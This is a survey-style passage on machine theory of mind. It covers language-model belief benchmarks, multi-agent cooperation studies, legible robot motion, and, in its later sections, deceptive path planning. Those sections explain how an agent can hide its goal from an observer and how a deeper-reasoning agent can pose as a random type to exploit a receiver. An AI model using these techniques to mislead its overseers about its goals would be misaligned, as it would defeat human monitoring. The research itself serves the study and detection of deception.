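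A harder test used scenarios from the MMToM-QA benchmark, in which the observer has to work out what a person searching an apartment is looking for. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions about the person's goal | People | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with LAIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person has a true belief | 85.8 | 48.0 | 78.4 |
| Person has a false belief | 76.7 | 42.7 | 46.6 |
| Person has updated a belief | 65.0 | 2.7 | 80.4 |
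| All questions, including a fourth type | 74.0 | 34.0 | 67.5 |

LAIP nearly doubled GPT-4's overall score but hardly helped with false beliefs, possibly because the likelihoods still come from the language model. If the model misjudges what a mistaken person would do, the error carries over into the posterior when Bayes' rule is applied. The method also needs a separate request to the model for every hypothesis at every step. Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model may propose stereotyped explanations of people's behaviour. The language models in these tests are now old, so the gains might be smaller with current ones.

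### Acting on what others know

Researchers call the ability to answer questions about mental states literal theory of mind, and the ability to act well on them functional theory of mind. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf et al., 2026) compared the two on matching tasks. In the acting version, the model had to give characters certain beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For example, it might have to make Liam believe that a clock is in a cupboard when it isn't. In the other version, the model read a story in which these events had already happened and answered questions about it. The table gives the share of 440 false-belief tasks that each model completed without error.

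| Model | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

Most models that answered well acted much less well, but GPT-5 did both about equally well. It was also the only model to outperform the 40 human participants, although its results varied more across settings, such as a hotel or a wedding. The characters in these tasks always did as the model directed and never acted on their own.

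*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu et al., 2026) sets a harder problem, in which several agents have to work together in a simulated house. It has 300 tasks, nearly all for two or three agents. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. For example, the agents might have to put a picture frame on a particular cabinet when only one of them knows which one. Before accepting a task, Juneja and colleagues checked that agents could complete it when every agent had all the information.

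They ran each task three times and counted a run as successful if the agents got everything in the house into the required state. Afterwards, they asked each agent what the others knew. The hard set drew more heavily than the standard set on examples of tasks that models had already failed. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Model | Standard, acting | Standard, answering | Hard, acting | Hard, answering |
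|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

No model completed any hard task in all three runs. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what their partners know but can't reliably use it. The hard set supports this, since models answered correctly 45% of the time on average but acted successfully only 5% of the time. On the standard set, however, both averages are about 19%, and the two Gemini models acted successfully more often than they answered correctly. The gap on the hard set may therefore be partly due to its tasks resembling ones on which models had failed to act.

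The poor teamwork itself is harder to dismiss, since agents with full information had managed the same tasks. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and traced 37 to problems with who knew what. In the picture frame task, the agent that knew the right cabinet spent 15 turns on other jobs before telling anyone. By then, a second agent had guessed the wrong cabinet and sent a third to put the frame there, and the third agent had no messages left. The first agent had not worked out that its partners lacked the one fact they needed. Some of the weaker models may also have had trouble with the household actions.

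GPT-5 could plan alone when the other characters did as it directed, but the newer GPT-5.4 succeeded in fewer than a fifth of the standard EnactToM runs. EnactToM adds partners who make their own decisions and information that no single agent has. This suggests that having to act is not the main difficulty, at least for these two models.

### Nested beliefs, partial views and long interactions

Language models are most reliable when a short text describes everything that happened and the question is about one person. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 85% on BigToM, a benchmark of such stories. On questions about people's beliefs about other people's beliefs, with 15 possible answers, it scored 65% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 18%. But these nested beliefs may not be the main obstacle for stronger models. In Slater and colleagues' tasks, the newer models were roughly as good at inducing nested beliefs as simple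 ones, and in EnactToM, models failed at every depth of nesting.

Models have more trouble separating what they know from what a partner knows. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues had two copies of a model try to pick the same word without communicating. For example, one played a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words were "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". If both know the other's job, the natural choice is "stitches". If only the tailor knows, the tailor should pick "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring. If neither knows, Rocca and colleagues expect both to pick "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either job.

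Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two cases. When one player knew more than the other, most of the other 13 models made it in only about 20% to 30% of games, often because the better-informed player didn't take the other's ignorance into account. When neither player knew the other, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the instructions told it to think about what the other player knew. Rocca and colleagues did not test people, so it isn't clear how often two humans would both choose "bicycle".

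The same problem appears with images. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, gave nine models a task in which a speaker asks for an object but can't see everything the listener sees. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models ignored the speaker's viewpoint in 78% of trials, as young children tend to. Reasoning helped several of them considerably. In a second test, the models watched animated triangles and described what was happening. They described simple goal-directed movement much as adults do, but attributed too little intention in scenes that call for inferring what the triangles think. This test is closer to goal recognition than answering questions about a story is, because the models had to infer mental states from movement alone.

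Models also have difficulty tracking beliefs that change over time. Saxena and colleagues tested three models on DynToM, a benchmark with questions about how people's mental states change across a series of scenes. Each question has seven or eight possible answers, and the models scored between 13% and 36%. Worked examples raised Llama's score from 20% to 33% but helped the other two much less. Stronger models may do better, but there is little evidence on long interactions. Even the tasks in EnactToM allow only about 19 turns on average, far fewer than an assistant might have with the same person.

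## Does inferring a partner's goal improve teamwork?

Suppose two cooks who have just met are making a salad and can't talk to each other. Both go for the tomato, so nobody chops the lettuce, and they block each other's way to the knife. They know they want the same dish, but neither knows which part of the job the other has chosen.

Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with partners one has never trained with or agreed a plan with. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, describe the usual set-up for studying it. The researcher controls one agent, its partners follow their own policies, and nobody's goals conflict. This excludes partners who only pretend to cooperate. The traditional approach is to list the types of teammate an agent might meet and update the probability of each by Bayes' rule.

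### Bayesian Delegation

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, applied this approach to the sub-tasks of a shared job. In their method, Bayesian Delegation, each cook keeps a probability for every way of dividing the current sub-tasks among the team. It updates these probabilities by inverse planning, then does its own part of the most probable division.

Two cooks with two foods to chop can divide the work in four ways, including two in which both work on the same food. The prior excludes sub-tasks that can't start yet, such as plating a tomato that is still whole, and favours divisions whose sub-tasks the team can finish quickly. The likelihood of each division is calculated with the softmax choice rule and depends on how well each cook's latest move serves the cook's sub-task in that division.

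For example, suppose Anna has the tomato on her side of the kitchen and Ben has the lettuce on his. Each cook steps towards the food they intend to chop with probability 0.75 and directly away from it with probability 0.04. Ben first steps towards the lettuce while Anna stands still, which is equally likely under every division of the work. Then Anna steps towards the tomato and Ben takes another step towards the lettuce.

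| Division of work | At the start | After Ben's first step | After both have moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna tomato, Ben lettuce | 40% | 64% | 97% |
| Both lettuce | 20% | 32% | 3% |
| Both tomato | 20% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Anna lettuce, Ben tomato | 20% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

Anna includes her own moves in the calculation but leaves out her private plan, so she uses only evidence that Ben can see too. This helps the two cooks reach the same beliefs without talking. They reset their beliefs to a fresh prior whenever the team finishes a sub-task or a new one becomes possible.

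A cook also has to plan its movements once the sub-tasks are divided. If its partner has a different sub-task, the cook predicts the partner's path and plans a route around it. If they share a sub-task, the cook plans as if one planner controlled both of them, then carries out its own half of the plan. Cooks found that they could pass food across a counter by planning this way.

Wang and colleagues tested the method in three simulated kitchens. In the first, cooks could walk between the two sides. In the second, they had to pass through a narrow gap, and in the third, a counter confined each cook to one side. The recipes were a chopped tomato, a tomato and a lettuce on separate plates, and a salad combining both. The researchers ran each combination of kitchen and recipe 20 times, and each run ended when the cooks delivered the food or after 100 steps.

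They compared Bayesian Delegation with four other methods. "Fixed beliefs" starts with Bayesian Delegation's prior but never updates it. "Uniform priors" updates its beliefs but starts with every division of the work equally likely. "Divide and conquer" rules out two cooks sharing a sub-task. A "greedy" cook does whatever it can finish soonest and ignores its partner. The table gives averages for teams of identical cooks. A wasted move is one that undoes the cook's previous move.

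| Method | Steps, two cooks | Steps, three cooks | Sub-tasks finished, two cooks | Wasted moves, two cooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 98% | 1.0 |
| Fixed beliefs | 37.6 | 41.3 | 95% | 2.6 |
| Uniform priors | 50.4 | 56.8 | 94% | 5.3 |
| Divide and conquer | 71.6 | 67.2 | 61% | 13.1 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 75.9 | 57% | 17.2 |

### How much did watching the partner help?

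Bayesian Delegation was the fastest method, but with two cooks it finished only 2.3 steps sooner than fixed beliefs, which never updates its initial guess about how to divide the work. That gap is about one standard error of the difference, assuming the runs are independent. Uniform priors, which updates on its partner's behaviour but starts with no such guess, was 15 steps slower than Bayesian Delegation. In these kitchens, a sensible first guess therefore saved many more steps than updating it did.

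Updating beliefs mattered more with three cooks, where it saved 6.8 steps, a difference of about 2.4 standard errors. A third cook creates more ways to duplicate work or block someone. Adding one slowed teams with fixed beliefs by nearly four steps, while teams using Bayesian Delegation took about as long as they did with two cooks.

Inferring a partner's sub-task also helped little if the cook couldn't act on the inference. Divide and conquer updates its beliefs about its partner's sub-task too, but it can't represent two cooks working on the same one. It failed in the third kitchen, where the cooks had to pass food across the counter.

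Inferring a partner's goal hardly mattered when the recipe left little choice in the order of steps. All five methods did about equally well at making a chopped tomato in the open kitchen, because the only possible order is to chop it, plate it and deliver it. A salad allows three orders after the chopping, and in the divided kitchen neither cook can finish it alone, so the two must settle on the same order. Cooks with fixed beliefs often got stuck, with one holding a plate and the other the lettuce, each waiting for the other to put something down. Cooks using Bayesian Delegation could break this deadlock by yielding to their partner.

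Wang and colleagues also paired different kinds of cook that had never worked together. Here are the average steps with the two least flexible partners:

| Cook | With a divide-and-conquer partner | With a greedy partner |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| Uniform priors | 59.9 | 60.7 |
| Fixed beliefs | 60.4 | 63.3 |
| Same type as the partner | 71.6 | 71.1 |

Replacing one inflexible cook with a cook that could plan shared work saved 8 to 11 steps, even when the new cook never updated its beliefs. Updating its beliefs saved about one more step with the first partner and four with the second. When a partner follows a fixed habit, a cook may need only a plan that fits the habit, which it can have from the start.

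In a separate test, 45 people watched six scenes of two cooks at work and judged what each was doing. Bayesian Delegation matched their judgements better than the other four methods did, though this doesn't show that it makes a better teammate.

The program also had the full list of sub-tasks and a view of the whole kitchen, which a real newcomer would lack. But it couldn't detect when its own part of a shared sub-task was over, for example when a cook had passed the lettuce across the counter for chopping. Wang and colleagues expect coordination in larger groups to depend heavily on norms and conventions.

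### Learning to work with strangers

Bayesian Delegation plans each move from scratch, which is slow in complicated environments. The alternative is to train an agent in advance with many different partners. This usually produces a single generalist policy that works fairly well with all partners but adapts little to each one.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes an agent that chooses among several specialists. (Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without any practice together.) The agent's designers first trained ten pairs of simulated cooks in Overcooked, with random extra rewards for actions such as picking up plates, so that each pair developed different habits. They then grouped similar pairs, measuring similarity by the share of their score that two pairs kept after swapping partners. For example, if two pairs each score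 200 on their own and 150 after a swap, their similarity is 150/200, or 0.75. Finally, they trained a separate specialist to work with each group.

To choose a specialist, the agent uses neural networks that, like ToMnet, learn from examples to predict other agents' behaviour. One network per group predicts what a cook from that group would do next, and a general network does this for any cook. The agent adds up how far each group's predictions have differed from the general ones and uses the specialist for the group with the smallest total. It starts with a random specialist and can switch at every step.

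With ten new partners, this agent matched or beat a generalist in six of seven kitchens with a full view and in all seven with a limited one. Picking a partner policy at random did much worse, so the choice of specialist mattered. In the hardest kitchen, the agent's advantage over the generalist grew as training partners increased from 5 to 75. In a simpler signalling game, the two did about equally well when there were few training partners. A generalist may therefore be good enough if an agent's potential partners don't vary much.

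The agent's predictions covered 44 possible intentions, but a version that predicted only the next of six basic actions did nearly as well. Recognising a partner's general style apparently gave most of the benefit. The designers warn that too coarse a list of intentions can make different strategies look alike and lead the agent to pick the wrong specialist.

Many failures with strangers may also have a simpler explanation, that the situation is unfamiliar. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) noticed that trained cooks often broke down when a human left plates on several counters, even though they had all the skills needed to carry on. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up the same onion and putting it down. Perhaps they had never seen a kitchen with plates laid out that way.

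To test this, Gessler and colleagues trained ten cooks in the ordinary way, each with a copy of itself. They trained another ten the same way, but started episodes from situations recorded when different cooks played together. No cook trained with a different cook or had a separate partner model. The table gives the average scores.

| Kitchen | Own training partner, ordinary training | Stranger, ordinary training | Stranger, varied starting situations |
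|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

The first two kitchens had no coordination problem to solve, and training from varied starting situations removed most of the loss in the other three. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for measuring coordination with strangers. The experiment with specialists used all five kitchens but did not compare its agent with cooks trained from varied starting situations, so it is unclear how much of the agent's advantage such training would have matched.

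Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens where experience of many situations isn't enough. Cooks can see only nearby squares, and one may have to learn the recipe from what its partner does. Existing methods struggled with many of these kitchens, especially where partners had to work out how to signal to each other during the game. Inferring what a partner knows and wants should matter more in these kitchens, but the agents tested couldn't yet do it well.

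An agent built without a dedicated model of its partner may still learn one. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network with a memory to play Overcooked with partners who were fast or slow at each of two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving. The network could assign its partner a job and was rewarded only for soup. A simple decoder could read the partner's speed at each job from the network's memory, and became more accurate as the episode went on. When a partner with the opposite strengths took over halfway through, the network reassigned the jobs and soup production recovered.

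When the network couldn't assign jobs, its memory held much less information about the partner's speeds, even less than the memory of a network that could assign jobs but had trained with only one partner. Agents seem to learn this kind of information about a partner mainly when they can act on it.

In another test, the network couldn't see its partner and had to rely on what happened around it. It averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a network that had trained with one partner and 1.08 for a network with no memory. Since the network and its partner already had the same goal, the network needed to infer only how competent its partner was.

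### A partner with a private goal

Inference should be more useful when each partner has information about the goal that the other lacks. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a building game. A person and a robot arm take turns placing nine coloured pieces in a 4×4×4 grid. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and the structure has to match both.

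For each of four pictures that the person might have, the robot's language model, GPT-5.4 nano, predicted what a person with that picture would do and compared the prediction with the person's actual moves. As in LAIP, the language model's judgement replaced a computed likelihood. The robot used the resulting probabilities to plan, and an ordinary program checked that every move was physically possible.

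Five graduate students each played with three versions of the robot. They needed 5.2 steps on average with the full version, and 6.4 with a version that used the same language model but did not infer the person's picture. With the third version, which used a policy trained by reinforcement learning, only one student finished, in nine steps, and the others gave up in frustration after 8 to 14. The average trust score was 68.6 before the experiment, 84.9 after the full version, 81.1 after the version without inference and 57.1 after the reinforcement learning policy.

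The full version started by giving each picture a probability of 25%, and its average probability for the right one rose at both updates. But with five participants, a reduction of 1.2 steps is weak evidence that this inference helped. The students could also talk to both language-model robots. An instruction such as "put the red piece on the left" may give the robot as much information as watching several turns, and everyone finished the task with the robot that made no estimate. Mangalindan and colleagues did not test the robots without speech, where inference might have helped more.

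In simulations, two reinforcement learning policies that had trained together succeeded every time, in five steps on average. Two language-model players succeeded in 60% of their games and took 12 steps on average. A language-model player paired with a reinforcement learning policy failed all ten games. Partners who have trained together can do very well without inferring each other's goals during play, but the habits they learn may not work with other partners.

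The person and the robot wanted a structure that satisfied them both. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) considers teammates who may want different things. A goal is worth pursuing only if the agent would benefit from it and the team can achieve it. If a dish takes two cooks and only one of them wants it, that cook should choose another dish. An agent can therefore use what it infers about a teammate's goal to decide whether to cooperate, as well as how.

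### When both partners try to predict each other

Two people who meet in a corridor often step to the same side. Each sees that they are about to collide but doesn't allow for the other's reaction.

In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) simulated a similar situation on a three-by-three grid. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions that should bring about its preferred outcomes and reduce its uncertainty. Two agents start in opposite corners and have to swap places. The shortest route for each goes through the centre, and if they meet there, they are stuck permanently.

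Pitliya and colleagues gave one agent a planner that simulates both agents up to three steps ahead. At each step, the planner combines each action the other agent might take with each of its own agent's options, and predicts what both agents would then see and believe. It then works backwards from the possible outcomes to choose its agent's first action, giving more weight to the actions it expects from the other agent.

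Without this planner, both agents entered the centre and got stuck. With it, the first agent predicted that the other would use the centre, so it went round. In a second task, both agents knew of one apple in a corner. Two agents without the planner both went for it, and one got nothing. The agent with the planner left it to the other and found an apple elsewhere.

These are single demonstrations, not averages over repeated runs. The agent also knew the other's goal in advance, so the experiment tests whether it could use this knowledge, not whether it could infer a goal. A rule such as "keep to the right" could also prevent collisions in the centre without any model of the other agent. Pitliya and colleagues left the case where both agents have such a planner for later work.

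In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied how two agents work together when each reasons about the other. They varied the depth of mentalising, which is how many layers of "I think that you think" an agent uses. An agent at depth 0 treats its partner as part of the surroundings. An agent at depth 1 assumes its partner is at depth 0, predicts what the partner will do and responds to that. An agent at depth 2 assumes its partner is at depth 1.

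In their simplest game, two language-model agents choose A or B at the same time. They get five points each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. If two agents at depth 1 each expect the other to choose A, both choose B and get nothing. An agent at depth 0 would have chosen A, as its partner expected. The table also gives results for a task in which two agents have to cross a small grid without blocking each other, and for making soup in Overcooked. Unfinished attempts count as 30 steps on the grid and 100 in Overcooked.

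| Depths of the two agents | Points, out of 75 | Steps to cross the grid | Steps in Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 23 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 30 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 28–30 | 95–99 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 6 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 6 | 49–51 |

Pairs did well only when one agent reasoned exactly one level deeper than the other. Giving both agents a model of their partner was hardly better than giving one to neither, because both models were wrong. If an agent moved from depth 1 to depth 2 while its partner stayed at depth 0, its score would fall from the maximum to zero.

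Mu and colleagues address this by inferring the partner's depth too. Their adaptive agent predicts what a partner at depth 0, 1 or 2 would do, counts the mistakes made for each depth, and responds to the prediction for the depth with the fewest. A second version chooses among the three predictions at random but favours depths with fewer mistakes. Both can coordinate with partners at different depths. The second is better suited to a partner whose depth changes, although it sometimes acts on a less likely prediction.

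### Making a goal easy to read

An agent can also make its partner's inference easier by choosing actions that reveal its goal early. The walker in the earlier street-grid example starts at (0,0) and may be going to the café at (4,6) or the library at (−4,6). If he wants the café, he can go north first or east first, and the two routes are equally long. Two steps north leave the probability that he is going to the café at 50%, because they bring him equally close to both places. Two steps east raise it to 88%, and four raise it to 98%.

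In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand one of two cups that stand close together. The straight path is predictable, but for a while it fits either cup. A path that curves out to the right is less predictable but shows sooner which cup the robot is reaching for. Dragan and colleagues confirmed in experiments that the two properties can conflict.

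Exaggeration helps only up to a point. If the walker goes two blocks too far east, to (6,0), the café is still 98% likely when the observer considers only the café and the library. But if the observer also allows for "none of these", weighted like a goal that involves six wasted steps, the café's probability falls from 94% at (4,0) to 72% at (6,0). Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found a similar effect with people. Exaggerating a robot's motion at first made its goal clearer, but too much exaggeration confused people and made them much less confident about the goal. Their planner therefore limits how surprising a movement can be.

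Legible motion also helped people working alongside a robot. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) compared legible motion with predictable motion and functional motion, which only has to reach the target. The 18 participants had to infer the robot's goal to choose their own matching action. Teamwork was more fluent with legible motion than with predictable motion. Functional motion could make coordination worse and lower people's opinion of the collaboration.

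Dragan's (2015) thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, extended the same mathematics to deception. A robot that can calculate which movement would best reveal its goal can also calculate which would best suggest a different goal.

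## Can an observer tell when an agent is hiding its goal?

A walker can keep his destination secret by taking a route that fits more than one destination. On the street grid, the café is at (4,6) and the library is at (−4,6). To reach the café from (0,0), he first walks straight up the middle street. An observer who compares the remaining distances gives each place a 50% probability for the first six of his ten steps. The café becomes more likely only when he turns east at (0,6). This is still one of the shortest routes, so hiding his destination adds no distance, and someone with nothing to hide might walk the same way.

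### Hiding the real goal or showing a false one

*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) applies a general distinction between two kinds of deception, drawn by the strategists Bell and Whaley. An agent can hide its real goal by keeping other goals just as plausible, or show a false goal by making it look more likely. The paper calls a step truthful if the observer then considers the real goal more likely than any other, and deceptive if not. The last deceptive point is the place on the route after which every step is truthful.

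The table compares four routes to the café, using exponential weights with β at 0.5 as before.

| Route to the café | Steps | Highest probability of the library | Steps left at the last deceptive point |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, then north | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| North, then east | 10 | 50% | 4 |
| One block west, then north, then east | 12 | 73% | 4 |
| To the library first, then east | 18 | 98% | 4 |

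By taking two extra steps, the walker can make the library look more likely than the café for most of the way. Going to the library's door is more convincing at first but takes 18 steps. It would also stop fooling a human observer as soon as the walker continued past the door, although the formula would still rate the library as more likely until he got back to the middle street.

None of the three deceptive routes hides the café for longer than the others. All of them give it away with four steps to go, and this limit follows from the map. Let a be the distance from the start to the real goal, b the distance from the start to the decoy, and c the distance between the two goals. The cost-difference formula for navigation subtracts each goal's distance from the start from its remaining distance. On a shortest route between the two goals, a point at distance r from the real goal is at distance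 c − r from the decoy. The two goals are equally likely there if

r − a = (c − r) − b

which gives

r = (c + a − b) / 2

On this map, r is (8 + 10 − 10)/2, or 4. A tie can't happen any closer to the café, because a point less than r from the café must be more than c − r from the library. Otherwise, the route between the two through that point would be shorter than c. If there are several decoys, the observer calculates r for each, and the smallest is the radius within which the agent can't hide its real goal.

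The radius can be zero. Suppose a pub also stands at (4,8), two blocks beyond the café. The pub is 12 steps from the start, so r is (2 + 10 − 12)/2 = 0. Every shortest route to the café is also the beginning of a shortest route to the pub, so the observer can't tell which place the walker is heading for until the walker stops.

Masters and Sardina tested several ways of planning deceptive routes on 50 problems from computer game maps, each with three false goals. They measured the share of routes that were still deceptive at various points before the radius.

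| Kind of route | Average length | Deceptive halfway to the radius | Deceptive just before the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shortest route | 216 | 40% | 12% |
| To the decoy first | 375 | 100% | 100% |
| Straight to the point of the tie, then to the goal | 245 | 76% | 74% |
| Shortest route that avoids all truthful steps before the radius | 249 | 100% | 100% |

Staying hidden all the way to the radius added only about 15% to the length of the journey. The top row matters more to a suspicious observer, because 40% of those routes were deceptive by this definition at the halfway mark even though the program that planned them was not trying to deceive anyone. An observer who took every such step as a sign of deceit would accuse many honest travellers.

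### Does it help to expect deception?

Masters and Sardina assume an observer who doesn't expect deception. A more suspicious observer could include concealment as a possible explanation, but the result depends heavily on how honest walkers usually choose their routes. Suppose one walker in a hundred is hiding his destination and always starts up the middle street. If honest walkers choose at random among the 210 shortest routes, only one in 210 begins with six steps north, so an observer who sees those six steps should be 68% sure that the walker is hiding something. But many people prefer a route with a single turn. If all honest walkers did, half of them would begin with six steps north, and the probability of concealment would be only 2%. In both cases the observer still can't tell whether the walker is going to the café or the library.

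Another defence is for the observer to expect less efficiency from the agent. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) describes an agent that plans its route by predicting what an observer will infer from it. The agent has to know how efficient the observer expects it to be. An observer who expects no efficiency at all (β = 0) can't be misled, so the agent may as well take the shortest route. But this observer can't learn anything from honest agents either.

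A warning alone doesn't seem to protect people from deception. Liu and colleagues asked 69 people, who knew the agent might be deceiving them, to judge where it was going. One deceptive agent considered only moves that made progress towards its real goal, and chose the one that left an observer most uncertain about that goal. The other mixed honest moves with irrational ones, which deceived observers more but earned the agent less reward. People identified both agents' goals less reliably than an honest agent's, although the goals became clearer as the agents made more moves.

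An observer who meets the same agent many times can learn its habits. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a neural network guess an agent's destination from about the first half of each trip, then learn from the complete trip. Over hundreds of trips, fixed ways of hiding became predictable, and the network identified the destination earlier and earlier. Changing the route after each trip did not prevent this, because the agent was only reacting to what the network had already learned. An agent that also anticipated how the network would learn stayed hidden longer, but its routes were slightly longer. When simulated pirates used the network's guesses to chase the agents, however, they caught every kind of agent more often as the network gained experience.

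This observer had an advantage many others lack, because it found out the true destination after every trip. Masters and Sardina note that a path seen in full always ends at its goal, whereas other deceptions may not be discovered for months or years, if ever. Someone who sells bad advice, for example, may never reveal his real goal. An observer can't learn from past cases without knowing which were deceptive.

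### Depth of mentalising

An agent that plans its route around what an observer will infer is reasoning one layer deeper than the observer. Depth of mentalising counts these layers, but *Mind Your Theory* (2024) and the experiments below number each layer one lower than Mu and colleagues did for their teammates.

An agent at depth −1 treats everyone else as part of the surroundings. An agent at depth 0 infers what others want but assumes that they are not thinking about it. An agent at depth 1 can predict what an agent at depth 0 will infer, and can therefore steer those inferences. Most of the observers in earlier sections, including those that use Bayesian IRL, are at depth 0.

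*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) sets out the usual formal model of this, the interactive POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes an agent that can't see the whole situation and keeps a probability for each possibility. The interactive version adds a model of the other agent to each possible situation. That model can include the other agent's goals and beliefs, among them its beliefs about the first agent, and so on. Nobody can compute endless nesting exactly, so in practice programs stop at a fixed depth.

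Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use a game with two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. A player can pay to listen for the tiger, but hears it from the wrong side 15% of the time. After hearing it twice on the left, a player alone in the game can be 97% sure that it is there. If a second player may have opened a door between the two growls, the tiger may have moved, so the first growl could be out of date. A player who treats the other as random noise allows for this by the same amount every time, while a player with a model of the other can work out whether the other had any reason to open a door, and can revise that model as the game goes on.

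However, an observer that reasons to a fixed depth can't represent an agent one layer deeper than itself. Its model of that agent would have to include a complete model of its own reasoning, which would already contain the model of the agent. An observer at depth 0 therefore has only agents at depth −1 on its list of candidates. An agent at depth 1 is missing from the list, just as the station was missing when the walker passed the café. A longer list of goals wouldn't help, because the observer would still not account for the agent planning around the observer's inferences.

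### Posing as a random partner

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, used a repeated ultimatum game to study how a deeper agent can exploit this. In each of 12 rounds, a sender has one unit of money and offers a receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, the sender keeps the rest; otherwise neither gets anything.

The receiver is at depth 0 and knows of three types of sender. Two are self-interested. One needs to keep at least a tenth of the money for the deal to be worthwhile, and the other at least half. Both start with offers close to zero and raise them when the receiver refuses. The third type makes every offer with equal probability, whatever the receiver answers.

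The receiver handles all three types of sender well. It soon recognises a self-interested sender from the low first offer, and refuses until the offers stop improving. Refusing a random sender has no effect on the next offer, so the best policy is to accept any offer.

A sender at depth 1 can predict how the receiver will interpret its offers. It starts with a fairly high offer, which a self-interested sender would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. On average, the deceptive sender keeps 40% more than the receiver expects if its own threshold is 0.1, and 70% more if its threshold is 0.5.

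A simplified version of the game shows why the low offers don't change the receiver's mind. Suppose the receiver is certain that self-interested senders never open with more than 0.3. An opening offer of 0.5 rules that type out, leaving only "random". Suppose the other eleven offers are all 0 or 0.1. A random sender would produce such a run about once in 140 million games. Yet the probability that the sender is random stays at 100%, because Bayes' rule only divides probability among the types the receiver is considering. The low offers also don't fit the random type any worse than other offers would, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any particular sequence.

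Observers' models of other agents commonly include a random type. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi describe a "no-information" model, in which every action of the other agent is equally likely, as one of the simplest an observer can use. It is a sensible fallback when a partner's behaviour makes no sense, but a deceiver can imitate it. Alon and colleagues add that removing the random type wouldn't prevent this kind of deception as long as the receiver treats some other type more favourably than it would treat the deceiver.

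Alon and colleagues call the sender's policy deceptive because it meets four conditions. It does at least as well for the sender as any other policy, it makes a false type look at least as likely as the true one, it leads the receiver to act against its own interests, and the sender is at a greater depth than the receiver. The last condition makes this definition narrower than Ward and colleagues', since a lie between two agents of equal depth wouldn't count. The definition is broad in another way, since it also counts the receiver as deceptive when it turns down a self-interested sender's offers in order to get better ones.

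### Testing whether any explanation fits

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) points out that the most likely type on the list may still be wrong. An observer can therefore also ask whether the agent's behaviour would be normal for that type.

*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) gives an example in which an agent has three possible actions. The table shows the probability of each action on each turn under the observer's hypothesis, and the action the agent took.

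| Turn | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |

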